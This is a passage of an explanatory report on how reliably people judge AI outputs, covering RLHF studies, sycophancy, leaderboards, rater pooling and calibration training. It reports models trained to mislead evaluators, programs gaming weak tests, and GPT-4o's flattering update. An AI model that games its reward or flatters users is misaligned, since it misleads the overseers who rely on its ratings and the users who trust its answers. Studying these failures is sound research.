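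All evaluators rated their confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. After the AI model was trained, they accepted more wrong answers about stories with 100% confidence and more wrong programs with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn against reading the ratings as probabilities.

The payments for judging programs encouraged students to claim certainty. At 100% confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75%, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one $2. Choosing "unsure" earned $2. A student with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for honestly choosing "unsure". Claiming certainty paid best whenever the chance of being right was above one in six. The change after training is more informative because the payments stayed the same, but it still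 doesn't measure how overconfident people were.

The experiment also does not show that overconfident raters taught the models to mislead. The people who evaluated the models did not supply the rewards used to train them, and the programming reward did not come from human ratings.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who tried to build on this work, report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut off each story after a few hundred words. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story.

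The story model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it, so all the story model could do was argue well. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model but gave both models the full stories. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed around 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the full stories evidently accounted for most of the improvement.

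In a reply printed in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that a reward model without the story resembles a rater who has no time to check a long document. The comparison fits some raters, but the original paper did not mention that the stories were shortened and presented the training as ordinary practice. Its results for stories are better evidence of what happens when a reward depends almost entirely on how convincing an argument sounds.

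The critique does not repeat the human evaluation, so it leaves open whether a model that is right 72% of the time could still make its remaining errors more convincing. Even if it did, people might accept fewer false answers in total. If a model gets 51 of 100 questions wrong and people accept 46.7% of its wrong answers, they accept about 24. If it gets 28 wrong and they accept 70.2%, they accept about 20.

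The programming results are less affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read ones. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Agreement with the user

Raters can also reward a false answer because it agrees with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's views even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or wrongly challenged a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake.

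The agreeing replies had a higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several new replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies to pick from. On the other questions, the same procedure made agreement less common. So stronger optimisation can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which replies the reward model scores higher.

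Even when most raters prefer replies that agree with the user, agreement doesn't always get a higher average reward, because a few errors that nearly all raters recognise can outweigh many that fool a slight majority. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the result depends on the average of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply in a pair. If 55% prefer it in nine pairs but only 5% do in a tenth, the nine pairs add about 1.8 to the total and the tenth subtracts about 2.9, so correcting the user gets the higher average reward.

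Raters might favour agreement out of politeness or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the reply, because that person is especially likely to hold the mistaken belief. They have not tested this idea, but ordinary chatbot users do rate replies to their own questions.

In April 2025, OpenAI used such feedback in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

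Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI has since called the release the wrong decision and promised to let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

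This case shows that users' approval can mislead a developer about a real product. It's unclear how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that the ratings likely played a role. The case also doesn't establish that users were overconfident. Someone might approve of a flattering answer because they believe it or just because they enjoy it, and OpenAI's account includes no measure of how sure users were.

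In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with errors users discover later, such as a wrong opening time, but it would do little about false answers they continue to believe.

### Rewards that rely less on human judgment

For mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that a computer has verified as correct instead of relying on raters' impressions. Van Duijn and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When Wen and colleagues used this method, rewarding correct answers and programs that passed *all* the tests, correctness rose, and false acceptance increased much less than before. Evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated when judging programs.

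But people still decide what the computer checks. A computer also ran the two easy tests in the main programming experiment, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests without solving the problem. Most questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether a job offer is good, have no automatic test.

Rewarding only correctness also gives a model no incentive to express its uncertainty accurately. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model is 51% or 99% sure, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small models and found that rewarding correctness alone generally left them the most overconfident.

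Some of the other rewards used the Brier score, the squared distance between stated confidence and the outcome. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.40 when it states 100% confidence but only 0.24 when it states 60%. The score therefore rewards honest statements of confidence, provided that the developers know which answers are right.

Where no computer can check an answer, developers can ask raters to look up the facts. Hosking and colleagues told their workers to use Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still found far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The workers may not have had time to search. They were paid £0.60 to check two outputs for seven kinds of error and typically earned above £13 an hour, so most probably spent less than three minutes on both outputs.

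More time and better pay would help, but raters who choose what to look up may skip the false answers they feel surest are correct. Developers could avoid this by requiring a source for every factual claim, though this would cost much more. Raters would still have to judge whether the source is reliable and supports the claim.

Developers also increasingly replace human raters with AI models, which van Duijn and colleagues describe as a way to avoid the bottleneck of human rating. AI raters can follow written principles, such as putting accuracy before agreeableness. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because written rules need not repeat the biases in people's choices.

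An AI rater can still inherit those biases if its developers used preference training. People also write the principles it follows, and they may test it by comparing its verdicts with human ones, in which case it would score better for sharing human mistakes. It can also miss errors on its own, as the AI judges in the study by Zhu and colleagues often did.

AI raters may also be more consistent than people, which makes any shared error worse. A fluent false answer has a reward advantage of 0.41 if 60% of human raters choose it, but 2.94 if an AI rater chooses it 95 times out of 100.

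## Can human ratings be trusted when AI systems are evaluated?

Researchers and companies use human ratings to evaluate AI systems. People mark a sample of a system's answers as right or wrong, or choose the better of two, and the results become its score. Any error the raters miss makes the score wrong.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time. Judge A from the first section, who accepts every answer, is then also right 95% of the time, but reports that the model is always right. Judge B, who catches 75% of false answers and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, is right only 89% of the time and reports that the model is right 87% of the time. In general:

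**reported score = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × m**

Here p is the share of the model's answers that are right, f is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and m is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If a second model is right 85% of the time, A gives both models 100%, while B gives them 87% and 80%. B ranks the models correctly but understates the gap between them.

B can also rank the models wrongly if one model's errors are more convincing. Wen and colleagues found that after one model had preference training, people accepted about 70% of its wrong answers about stories. If B accepted 70% of the errors of a model that is right 80% of the time, B would score it at 94%, six points higher than B's score for the model that is right 85% of the time.

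### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers can measure f and m only if they know which answers are right. They often don't, so they instead report how often their raters agree.

Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as true or false and agree on 90 of them. On each of the other 10, exactly one rater is right. On the 90, both may be right or both may be wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, but it doesn't measure accuracy either. Two raters who both mistake fluent answers for true ones will agree much more often than chance predicts.

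Readers of published evaluations often can't tell what the raters were agreeing about. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers in which people rated long AI-written texts. Only about half included the guidelines for raters or explained why the researchers had chosen the qualities to rate. The review's own readers also had trouble agreeing. After weeks of training, they matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions about a paper, such as whether it gave the number of raters (a kappa of 0.51).

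In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how raters reach their verdicts. Three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, in three rounds. In the first round, they scored answers on criteria such as correctness and relevance. In the second, they rated their satisfaction with answers to everyday problems. In the third, they only had to report errors in answers to questions about things that didn't exist, such as an invented summit in Brussels.

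In all three rounds, the evaluators favoured dense answers with many references, even when the references were unreliable or irrelevant. They often missed factual errors and contradictions in such answers. They also rarely objected to misplaced information. For example, one chatbot recommended cherry-blossom festivals to someone who could travel to Japan only in mid-May, and mentioned at the end that the blossoms would probably be over. The evaluators sometimes confused the criteria, for example by treating a lack of depth as a lack of correctness. When a chatbot planned a train journey without giving a timetable, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance, one the middle score and one the highest.

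The study had only three evaluators, so it can show how evaluators miss errors but not how often. The researchers also decided what counted as an error, and some of their examples are debatable. For example, they criticise the evaluators for accepting an answer in which Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter did not exist and then listed UNESCO's other work in the field.

### Voting leaderboards

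Public leaderboards collect votes from many more people. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how one of them, Chatbot Arena, works. A visitor enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. Hiding the names stops visitors from voting for a model because it is famous, but it doesn't help them if they don't know the right answer.

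Votes depend partly on style. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Answers with more bold text or a more varied vocabulary won more often, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote the answer, its length and other features.

These effects are small in any one vote. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival has 11% higher odds of winning, so it would win an otherwise even contest about 53% of the time. But a model that always uses a lot of bold text gets this advantage in every contest, and many models are ranked close together. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

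A well-organised answer may be easier to use and a longer one may be more complete, so this doesn't show that formatting misleads voters. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests and found no clear sign that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing both. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard has shown the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Such an adjustment can't correct for factual errors that voters miss, because it uses no information about which answers are true.

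Citations provide a more direct test, because researchers can check whether a source supports the claim attached to it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to classify the citations in about 800 conversations in which people had compared chatbots that search the web. People preferred answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285), but they also preferred answers with more irrelevant citations, almost as strongly (0.273). They apparently counted the references without opening many of them, although the researchers warn that these are correlations and don't prove that the citations caused the preferences.

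Voters who know the subject may be less influenced by superficial features such as length. *SciArena* (2025) studied votes on a similar site, where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, and found that they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text. Length also affected their votes less, with a coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.33 in the study by Miroyan and colleagues. The two sites also differ in their questions and models, so expertise may not be the only reason.

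### When the model knows more than the judge

Experts can be wrong too, especially about questions at the limit of what they know. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. The best system, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them. It seemed at first to have failed several more, but when the experts rechecked, they found that the AI's answers were right and their own solutions contained subtle errors.

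As models improve, a mismatch between a model's answer and the experts' answer key becomes more likely to be the key's error. Suppose a model is right on 98% of problems and the key on 90%, and that their errors are independent and never produce the same wrong answer. The model will match the key on only 88% of problems, and the key will be wrong in about 85% of the cases where they differ. An evaluator who trusts the key will report that the model fails on 12% of problems, six times the true rate.

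Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found many such faults in existing tests. In three sets of questions from textbooks and other public sources, physicists who reviewed the answers marked wrong blamed the model for only 4 of 152 apparent errors. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong answer keys or faulty marking. Software made some of these mistakes. For example, one program rejected P/(3√6) because the key gave the same quantity as √6P/18.

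On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47% to 79%. But the corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. The model had answered about 95 of the 202 correctly, and 95 out of 116 would be 82%, so removing questions it had failed is enough to explain the rise. The physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt had seemed wrong, so they did not look for cases where a wrong answer matched an error in the answer key. Chandra and colleagues' results could also contain such errors, especially because some of their experts had used AI to help solve the problems.

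Some tasks have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can recognise good proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored proposals written by an AI, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model succeeds on a pair when it prefers the same proposal as the researcher whose scores serve as the key. Other researchers agreed with the key an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

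The 77% figure that the paper calls human accuracy is the rate at which researchers agreed on a favourable selection of pairs. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion and selection, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. If each pair had a right answer and researchers made independent errors, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. But they might share a preference for the wrong kind of proposal. About a fifth of their disagreements arose because they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and in those cases it isn't clear that anyone was wrong. Fable 5's lower score shows that it predicts these researchers' preferences less well than their colleagues do, but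 not whether it is worse at recognising good research.

### Pooling verdicts

One remedy is to combine several people's ratings. Postiglione and colleagues averaged deepfake ratings from about six people per video, giving more weight to people who had judged other videos accurately. Confident errors (ratings more than 0.7 from the truth) fell from 19% to 1.9% on one set of videos and from 17% to 1.0% on the other. Pooling AI detectors reduced their confident errors from 28% to 0.1% and from 32% to 0.9%. When the researchers combined people with detectors, no confident errors remained.

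Averaging reduces confident errors partly by making the group less confident. If two people are certain that a video is fake (a rating of 1) and three are certain that it is real (0), the unweighted average is 0.4, which doesn't count as a confident error even if the video is fake. But the groups were also more accurate, at 89% and 93%, compared with 74% and 78% for individuals.

Pooling works when most people would get the item right. If judges are independent and each is right with probability p, the majority of five is right with probability

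**10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵**

A majority vote among five judges is right when at least three of them are right, so its accuracy is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five are right. If the judges decide independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

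| Chance that each judge is right | One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every item | 75% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 40% on every item | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 90% on most items, 40% on three in ten | 75% | 79% | 75% |

The last row is probably closest to a real evaluation, where some errors fool most people. Its judges are right 75% of the time on average, like those in the first row, but adding more judges eventually makes the majority vote less accurate. The majority becomes almost certain to be right on the easy items and wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 70%.

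People in real crowds do make the same mistakes. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that online workers checking political statements often misjudged them because of how plausible they sounded. In most of the 13 cases the researchers singled out, workers had found a fact-checking site with the correct verdict but changed their answer to fit their own opinion.

### Confidence weights and abstention

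Giving confident judges more weight can help a correct minority win, but only if its members are much surer than the majority. If two judges are right and three are wrong, the average weight of the two must be more than 1.5 times that of the three. On the first set of deepfake videos, average confidence was 87% for right verdicts and 74% for wrong ones, a ratio of 1.18. If judges are instead weighted by how far their confidence exceeds 50%, so that a pure guess has no weight, the ratio rises to 1.57, just enough for two right judges to outvote three wrong ones.

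However, these averages include easy videos, and Koriat found that when a question misleads most people, the wrong majority tends to be more confident than the minority. Weighting answers by confidence also gives too much influence to people who habitually say they are 99% sure. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each confidence rating with the same person's average.

Judges can also abstain when they are unsure, but this makes their remaining verdicts more accurate only if their resolution is positive. If judge C from the first section withholds the 20 least confident verdicts, C's accuracy on the rest rises from 87% to 95%. Abstaining would not improve judge B's accuracy, because B's confidence never varies.

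Baig and colleagues' data show how unreliable confidence can be as a filter for ratings. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers agreed with others 59% of the time, compared with 53% for all researchers. After discussion, the figures were 68% and 49%, so discussion made strong confidence a better guide to agreement without raising agreement overall. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons involved strong confidence, so chance could have moved the 68% by several points.

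Judges who abstain can also distort a model's score. Suppose a model gets 72 of 80 easy questions right and 10 of 20 hard ones, or 82% overall. If the judges abstain on the hard questions and the evaluator leaves those questions out, the score rises to 90%. The evaluator needs to send the hard questions to someone who can check the answers, or at least report how many were left out.

### Hidden test items

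The most direct way to measure a rater's accuracy is to mix in items whose answers the researchers already know, without telling the rater which ones they are. Researchers can then count how often the rater accepts false answers and rejects correct ones. If the rater also states their confidence as a percentage, researchers can calculate their calibration and resolution. Researchers need a fair number of hidden items, because the score of a rater who is right 80% of the time will typically be off by about nine points with 20 items and four points with 100.

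In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists with PhD-level knowledge as they checked claims in long AI-written research reports about their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. To create the false test claims, the researchers altered sentences from the reports to imitate real AI mistakes, such as citing the wrong source or turning a cause into an effect. They only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which is much easier than checking a whole report.

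The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they had chosen the reports they felt most confident about and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists must therefore have judged between about half and three quarters of the unsupported claims correctly, depending on how well they did on the supported ones.

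The specialists did much better when they reviewed disputes than when they checked claims alone. An AI system challenged the existing verdicts and gave its evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. The AI systems became stronger from round to round, so some of the improvement may be due to better evidence.

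Researchers can also use hidden items to correct a model's score, by solving the formula at the start of this section for p:

**p = (reported score − m) / (1 − f − m)**

For judge B, who reported 87% (86.75% before rounding), this gives the true figure of 95%. For judge A, the denominator is zero, so no correction is possible.

The correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose B accepts 10% of the planted errors but 25% of the model's own. A model that is right 60% of the time would then get a corrected score of 67.5%. Attention checks are therefore a poor substitute, because their faults are obvious. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes an evaluation that used both attention checks and 210 items labelled by a better-trained team. The raters matched that team's labels 91% of the time on average, but both teams could share the same mistakes.

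For some tasks, nobody has a trustworthy set of answers. Researchers can plant an error in a long report, but they can't easily find a complex claim that is certainly true, so Huang and colleagues used narrow claims with a clear source. Their results therefore don't show how often raters wrongly reject harder true claims. For advice, there may be no single right answer to check raters against. Predictions can be used to test raters once the outcome is known. Some researchers similarly judge research ideas by the results of experiments, but this can take months and provides no answer for ideas that nobody tries.

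## What makes people better at judging their own accuracy?

Researchers who mix hidden test items into a rater's work can also show the rater the results. Psychologists have tested this kind of feedback since at least the 1950s, mostly with general-knowledge questions. Feedback is one of many remedies for misjudged confidence, and their effects differ. Some improve discernment, helping people catch more false items without rejecting more true ones. Some only make people more suspicious of everything. Others improve calibration without improving performance on the task, and a few help people see which of their own verdicts to doubt.

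### Feedback on one's own record

People who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a moderately difficult question are typically right only about 75% of the time, according to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried to close that gap. In their first experiment, people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and gave the probability that each answer was right. After each session, they saw a graph of how often they had been right at each level of confidence and discussed it with a researcher for five to ten minutes.

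Participants' calibration clearly improved, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. But the skill carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. Just 24 people received training across the two experiments, and about a third of the participants had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before they started.

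Shorter training can help a little. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students forecast American college football games over 11 weeks. The more demanding version of their training took less than half an hour and modestly reduced overconfidence.

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared the effects of feedback with those of teaching the subject. In the study, 84 students viewed 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard to place, and estimated the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of personal advice, such as to avoid extreme probabilities. A second group heard a 30-minute lecture on the periods, and a third did something unrelated. Everyone then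 judged 100 new slides.

| | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Overconfidence, before | Overconfidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard slides** | | | | |
| Feedback | 56% | 58% | 19 points | 11 points |
| Lecture | 57% | 71% | 18 points | 18 points |
| Neither | 58% | 60% | 19 points | 17 points |
| **Easy slides** | | | | |
| Feedback | 73% | 75% | 4 points | −2 points |
| Lecture | 74% | 81% | 4 points | 11 points |
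| Neither | 75% | 79% | 5 points | 2 points |

Feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't make the students better at telling the periods apart. They mostly stopped saying 0% and 100%, which left them slightly underconfident on the easy slides. Someone who learns this way to say 75% instead of 95% about a chatbot's answers may be much better calibrated and still be unable to tell which ones are false.

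The lecture, by contrast, made the students better judges, but on the easy slides their accuracy rose by 7 points and their confidence by about 14. Stone and Opel think this was a reasonable mistake. The lecturer had presented the features of each period as firm rules, and the students knew they had learned something but couldn't tell how much. Any help that improves people's judgment, including help from an AI, could have the same effect.

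Feedback on single answers can also mislead people about how well they are doing. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Their results were an unpleasant surprise, and they became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions. In another study, people became more overconfident after learning which of their answers to a vocabulary test were right, presumably because they thought they were doing well.

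### Why chatbot users rarely get such feedback

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration outside the laboratory. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that American forecasters gave reliable probabilities for rain and temperatures. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence.

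People may judge their own accuracy better when they make the same kind of judgment repeatedly and soon learn the outcome. A weather forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow will know by the following night whether it rained, and after a year can count how often it rained on days given that chance. Feedback may not fully explain why forecasters judge their accuracy well, though, because they also have years of practice with probabilities. A review of research up to 1980, whose summary appears in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), concludes that training improves calibration only to a limited extent.

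Theory also gives reason to doubt that people can become calibrated without learning the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a person with consistent beliefs should expect to be well calibrated if they learn each outcome as they go, but not in general if they don't.

Chatbot users seldom state how likely they think an answer is to be correct, and they usually learn whether it is correct only by checking. They tend to check the answers they doubt. Suppose someone is 60% sure of 20 answers and 95% sure of another 80, and checks only the first 20. They will learn whether 60% was the right figure, but nothing about the 80 answers they are most likely to act on.

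A better method is to check a random sample of the answers that seem certainly right. If 95% of such answers are true, a sample of 20 should contain about one error, and the chance of finding four or more is below 2%. A user who finds four errors therefore has good reason to be less sure in future. Few people are likely to do this for their own reading, but a company that employs raters can check their accuracy with hidden test items. The limited transfer that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found suggests that the items should resemble the raters' actual work.

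Thinking of reasons against an answer can make people's confidence in it more realistic, even without feedback. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and disregard the rest. When people listed reasons for and against the possible answers, their confidence became more realistic. In a second experiment, writing down a reason against their chosen answer helped, but writing down a reason for it did not. A chatbot's explanation usually consists of reasons for its answer, so readers have to think of the reasons against it themselves.

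### Estimates before and after a task

People may also learn something about their accuracy just from how a task feels. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, had people and chatbots play three games and estimate their scores before and after. Nobody learned their results in the main rounds. In the first game, they had 15 seconds to say what each of 20 quick sketches depicted. The second game had 22 trivia questions, and the third had 30 questions about life at an unnamed university, such as whether one sports team had higher grades than another.

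| | Expected score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches, of 20** | | | |
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| **Trivia, of 22** | | | |
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| **University questions, of 30** | | | |
| People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
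| ChatGPT | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

People lowered their estimates after every game, while most of the chatbots raised theirs. Bittel writes in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. That claim is too strong, because Claude Haiku lowered its estimates in both games it played, bringing them closer to its real scores. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparison may no longer hold.

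People can lower their estimates without judging their own performance more accurately. Cash and colleagues measured the gap between each person's estimate and their score, and it clearly shrank only for the sketches, from 2.95 to 2.36. It fell slightly for the university questions, from 4.84 to 4.28, but that change could be due to chance. On the trivia, people started out about right and then became too pessimistic. They thought they had got fewer than 10 of 22 questions right, although guessing between the two possible answers would have got them 11 on average.

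People seem to have noticed that the questions were hard but couldn't tell how this affected their scores. They may not notice difficulty in every task. *Metacognition about the past and future* reports that, in a study of 200 visual judgments, people were about as overconfident after making a judgment as before it. Someone reading a chatbot's answer may have less chance to notice the difficulty, because the chatbot finds the answer and the result reads smoothly however hard the question was.

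### Training people to recognise AI faces

*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, Australian National University, June 2026) is the clearest recent case of training that improved discernment and apparently confidence too. The study started from the finding that AI faces tend to be unusually average. People rate them as more symmetrical, well proportioned and attractive than real faces, and as less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Yet people often assume that an odd-looking face is the fake one.

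Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, describes how the researchers trained 45 people in six blocks of 96 tasks. In each task, participants saw a face, learned whether it was real or AI-made, and rated it on one of the six qualities, such as symmetry. The researchers never said which qualities went with which kind of face, so participants had to work that out from the examples.

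Participants took tests before and after the training, with faces that hadn't appeared in it. In one test, they had to pick the AI face out of three, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. The researchers, Dawel, Mah and colleagues, report in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that accuracy on this test rose from 40% to 80%. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. A control study showed that taking the test twice didn't explain the gains, and a Canadian laboratory got equally strong results.

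General suspicion can't raise scores on this kind of test, because exactly one of the three faces is fake. The gain must therefore come from better discernment. If people's impressions follow bell curves, 40% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2 and 80% to a d′ of about 1.65. The higher figure is nearly as good as people's discernment of true and false headlines. Outside the laboratory, however, people usually see one face at a time and can still be too trusting or too suspicious.

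Dawel and colleagues also report that participants' confidence was appropriately calibrated only after the training, and that they became more confident in their correct judgments. The study's summary calls this "metacognitive insight", which suggests that their confidence had begun to differ between right and wrong verdicts. Better discernment alone would produce some of this improvement. By the formula from the section on lies, a verdict one standard deviation from the threshold is right 56% of the time when d′ is 0.24 and 84% when it is 1.65. People whose firm impressions become more reliable will have better resolution even if they use their evidence no better than before. An M-ratio, which compares people's confidence with the evidence available to them, could show whether the training also improved self-knowledge.

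### Whether the skill will last

All the AI faces in the training came from one image generator, StyleGAN3. Dawel and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the training works for other generators or how long its benefits last. It may stay useful longer than training based on visual glitches. Developers want to remove mistakes such as extra ears, and Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that such clues can vanish with a software update or a different prompt. An average face, by contrast, results from learning the patterns that many photographs share. Some people may already detect AI faces without relying on glitches. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) briefly trained people to notice glitches. The training helped people with exceptional face-recognition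 skills and ordinary people about equally, and the researchers concluded that the exceptional group was using other cues.

But AI faces may not stay average. Developers could train a model to produce more distinctive ones, and a fraudster can generate 100 faces and pick the oddest one.

People who have learned that they can pick out the AI face 80% of the time may stay just as sure if the cues disappear and their accuracy falls to 33%. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, describes the same problem among the general public, who still rely on outdated visual cues. Training would therefore need regular updates with labelled faces from new generators, and a test that shows people their current success rate.

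Equivalent training is harder to imagine for chatbot answers, because the same model writes both the true and the false ones. A reader could study thousands of labelled answers without finding a style that belongs only to the false ones. They might learn which topics a chatbot gets wrong, such as obscure quotations, but this would help only until a new version of the chatbot was released.

### Media literacy and suspicion

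Media-literacy training teaches people habits such as checking who published a story and being wary of sensational headlines. Researchers can easily overestimate how much it helps people spot false stories if they test only false ones. Suppose that before a course, people reject 50 of 100 false stories and 20 of 100 true ones, and that afterwards they reject 69 and 37. They catch 19 more false stories, but their d′, which measures how well they tell false stories from true ones, is still about 0.8. If 900 of the next 1,000 stories they read are true, they will judge 636 correctly, compared with 770 at their earlier rates.

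In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment*, Guess and colleagues (2020) gave people media literacy tips modelled on a Facebook campaign. The tips lowered belief in both false and mainstream headlines, but more so for the false ones. Discernment, measured as the difference between people's ratings of the two kinds of headline, grew by 26.5% in a representative American sample.

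Researchers disagree about whether "inoculation" games, in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by using them, improve discernment. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) re-analysed five studies of two such games. They found that when the true and false items were comparable, players mostly just said "false" more often. A later meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which also used signal detection theory but covered many more inoculation experiments, found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. The disagreement may partly be about which games and test items to include.

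None of these results is about confidence, and neither is Nahar and colleagues' finding that a warning beside a chatbot's answers helped people recognise false answers. Much like the students who heard the art lecture, people who have just taken a course on spotting false news know they have learned something, but without a test they can only guess how much.

### Showing people how sure the AI is

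Developers can also show how confident a model is in each answer, using a percentage or a phrase like "I'm not sure". Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence helped participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, mainly because they copied fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

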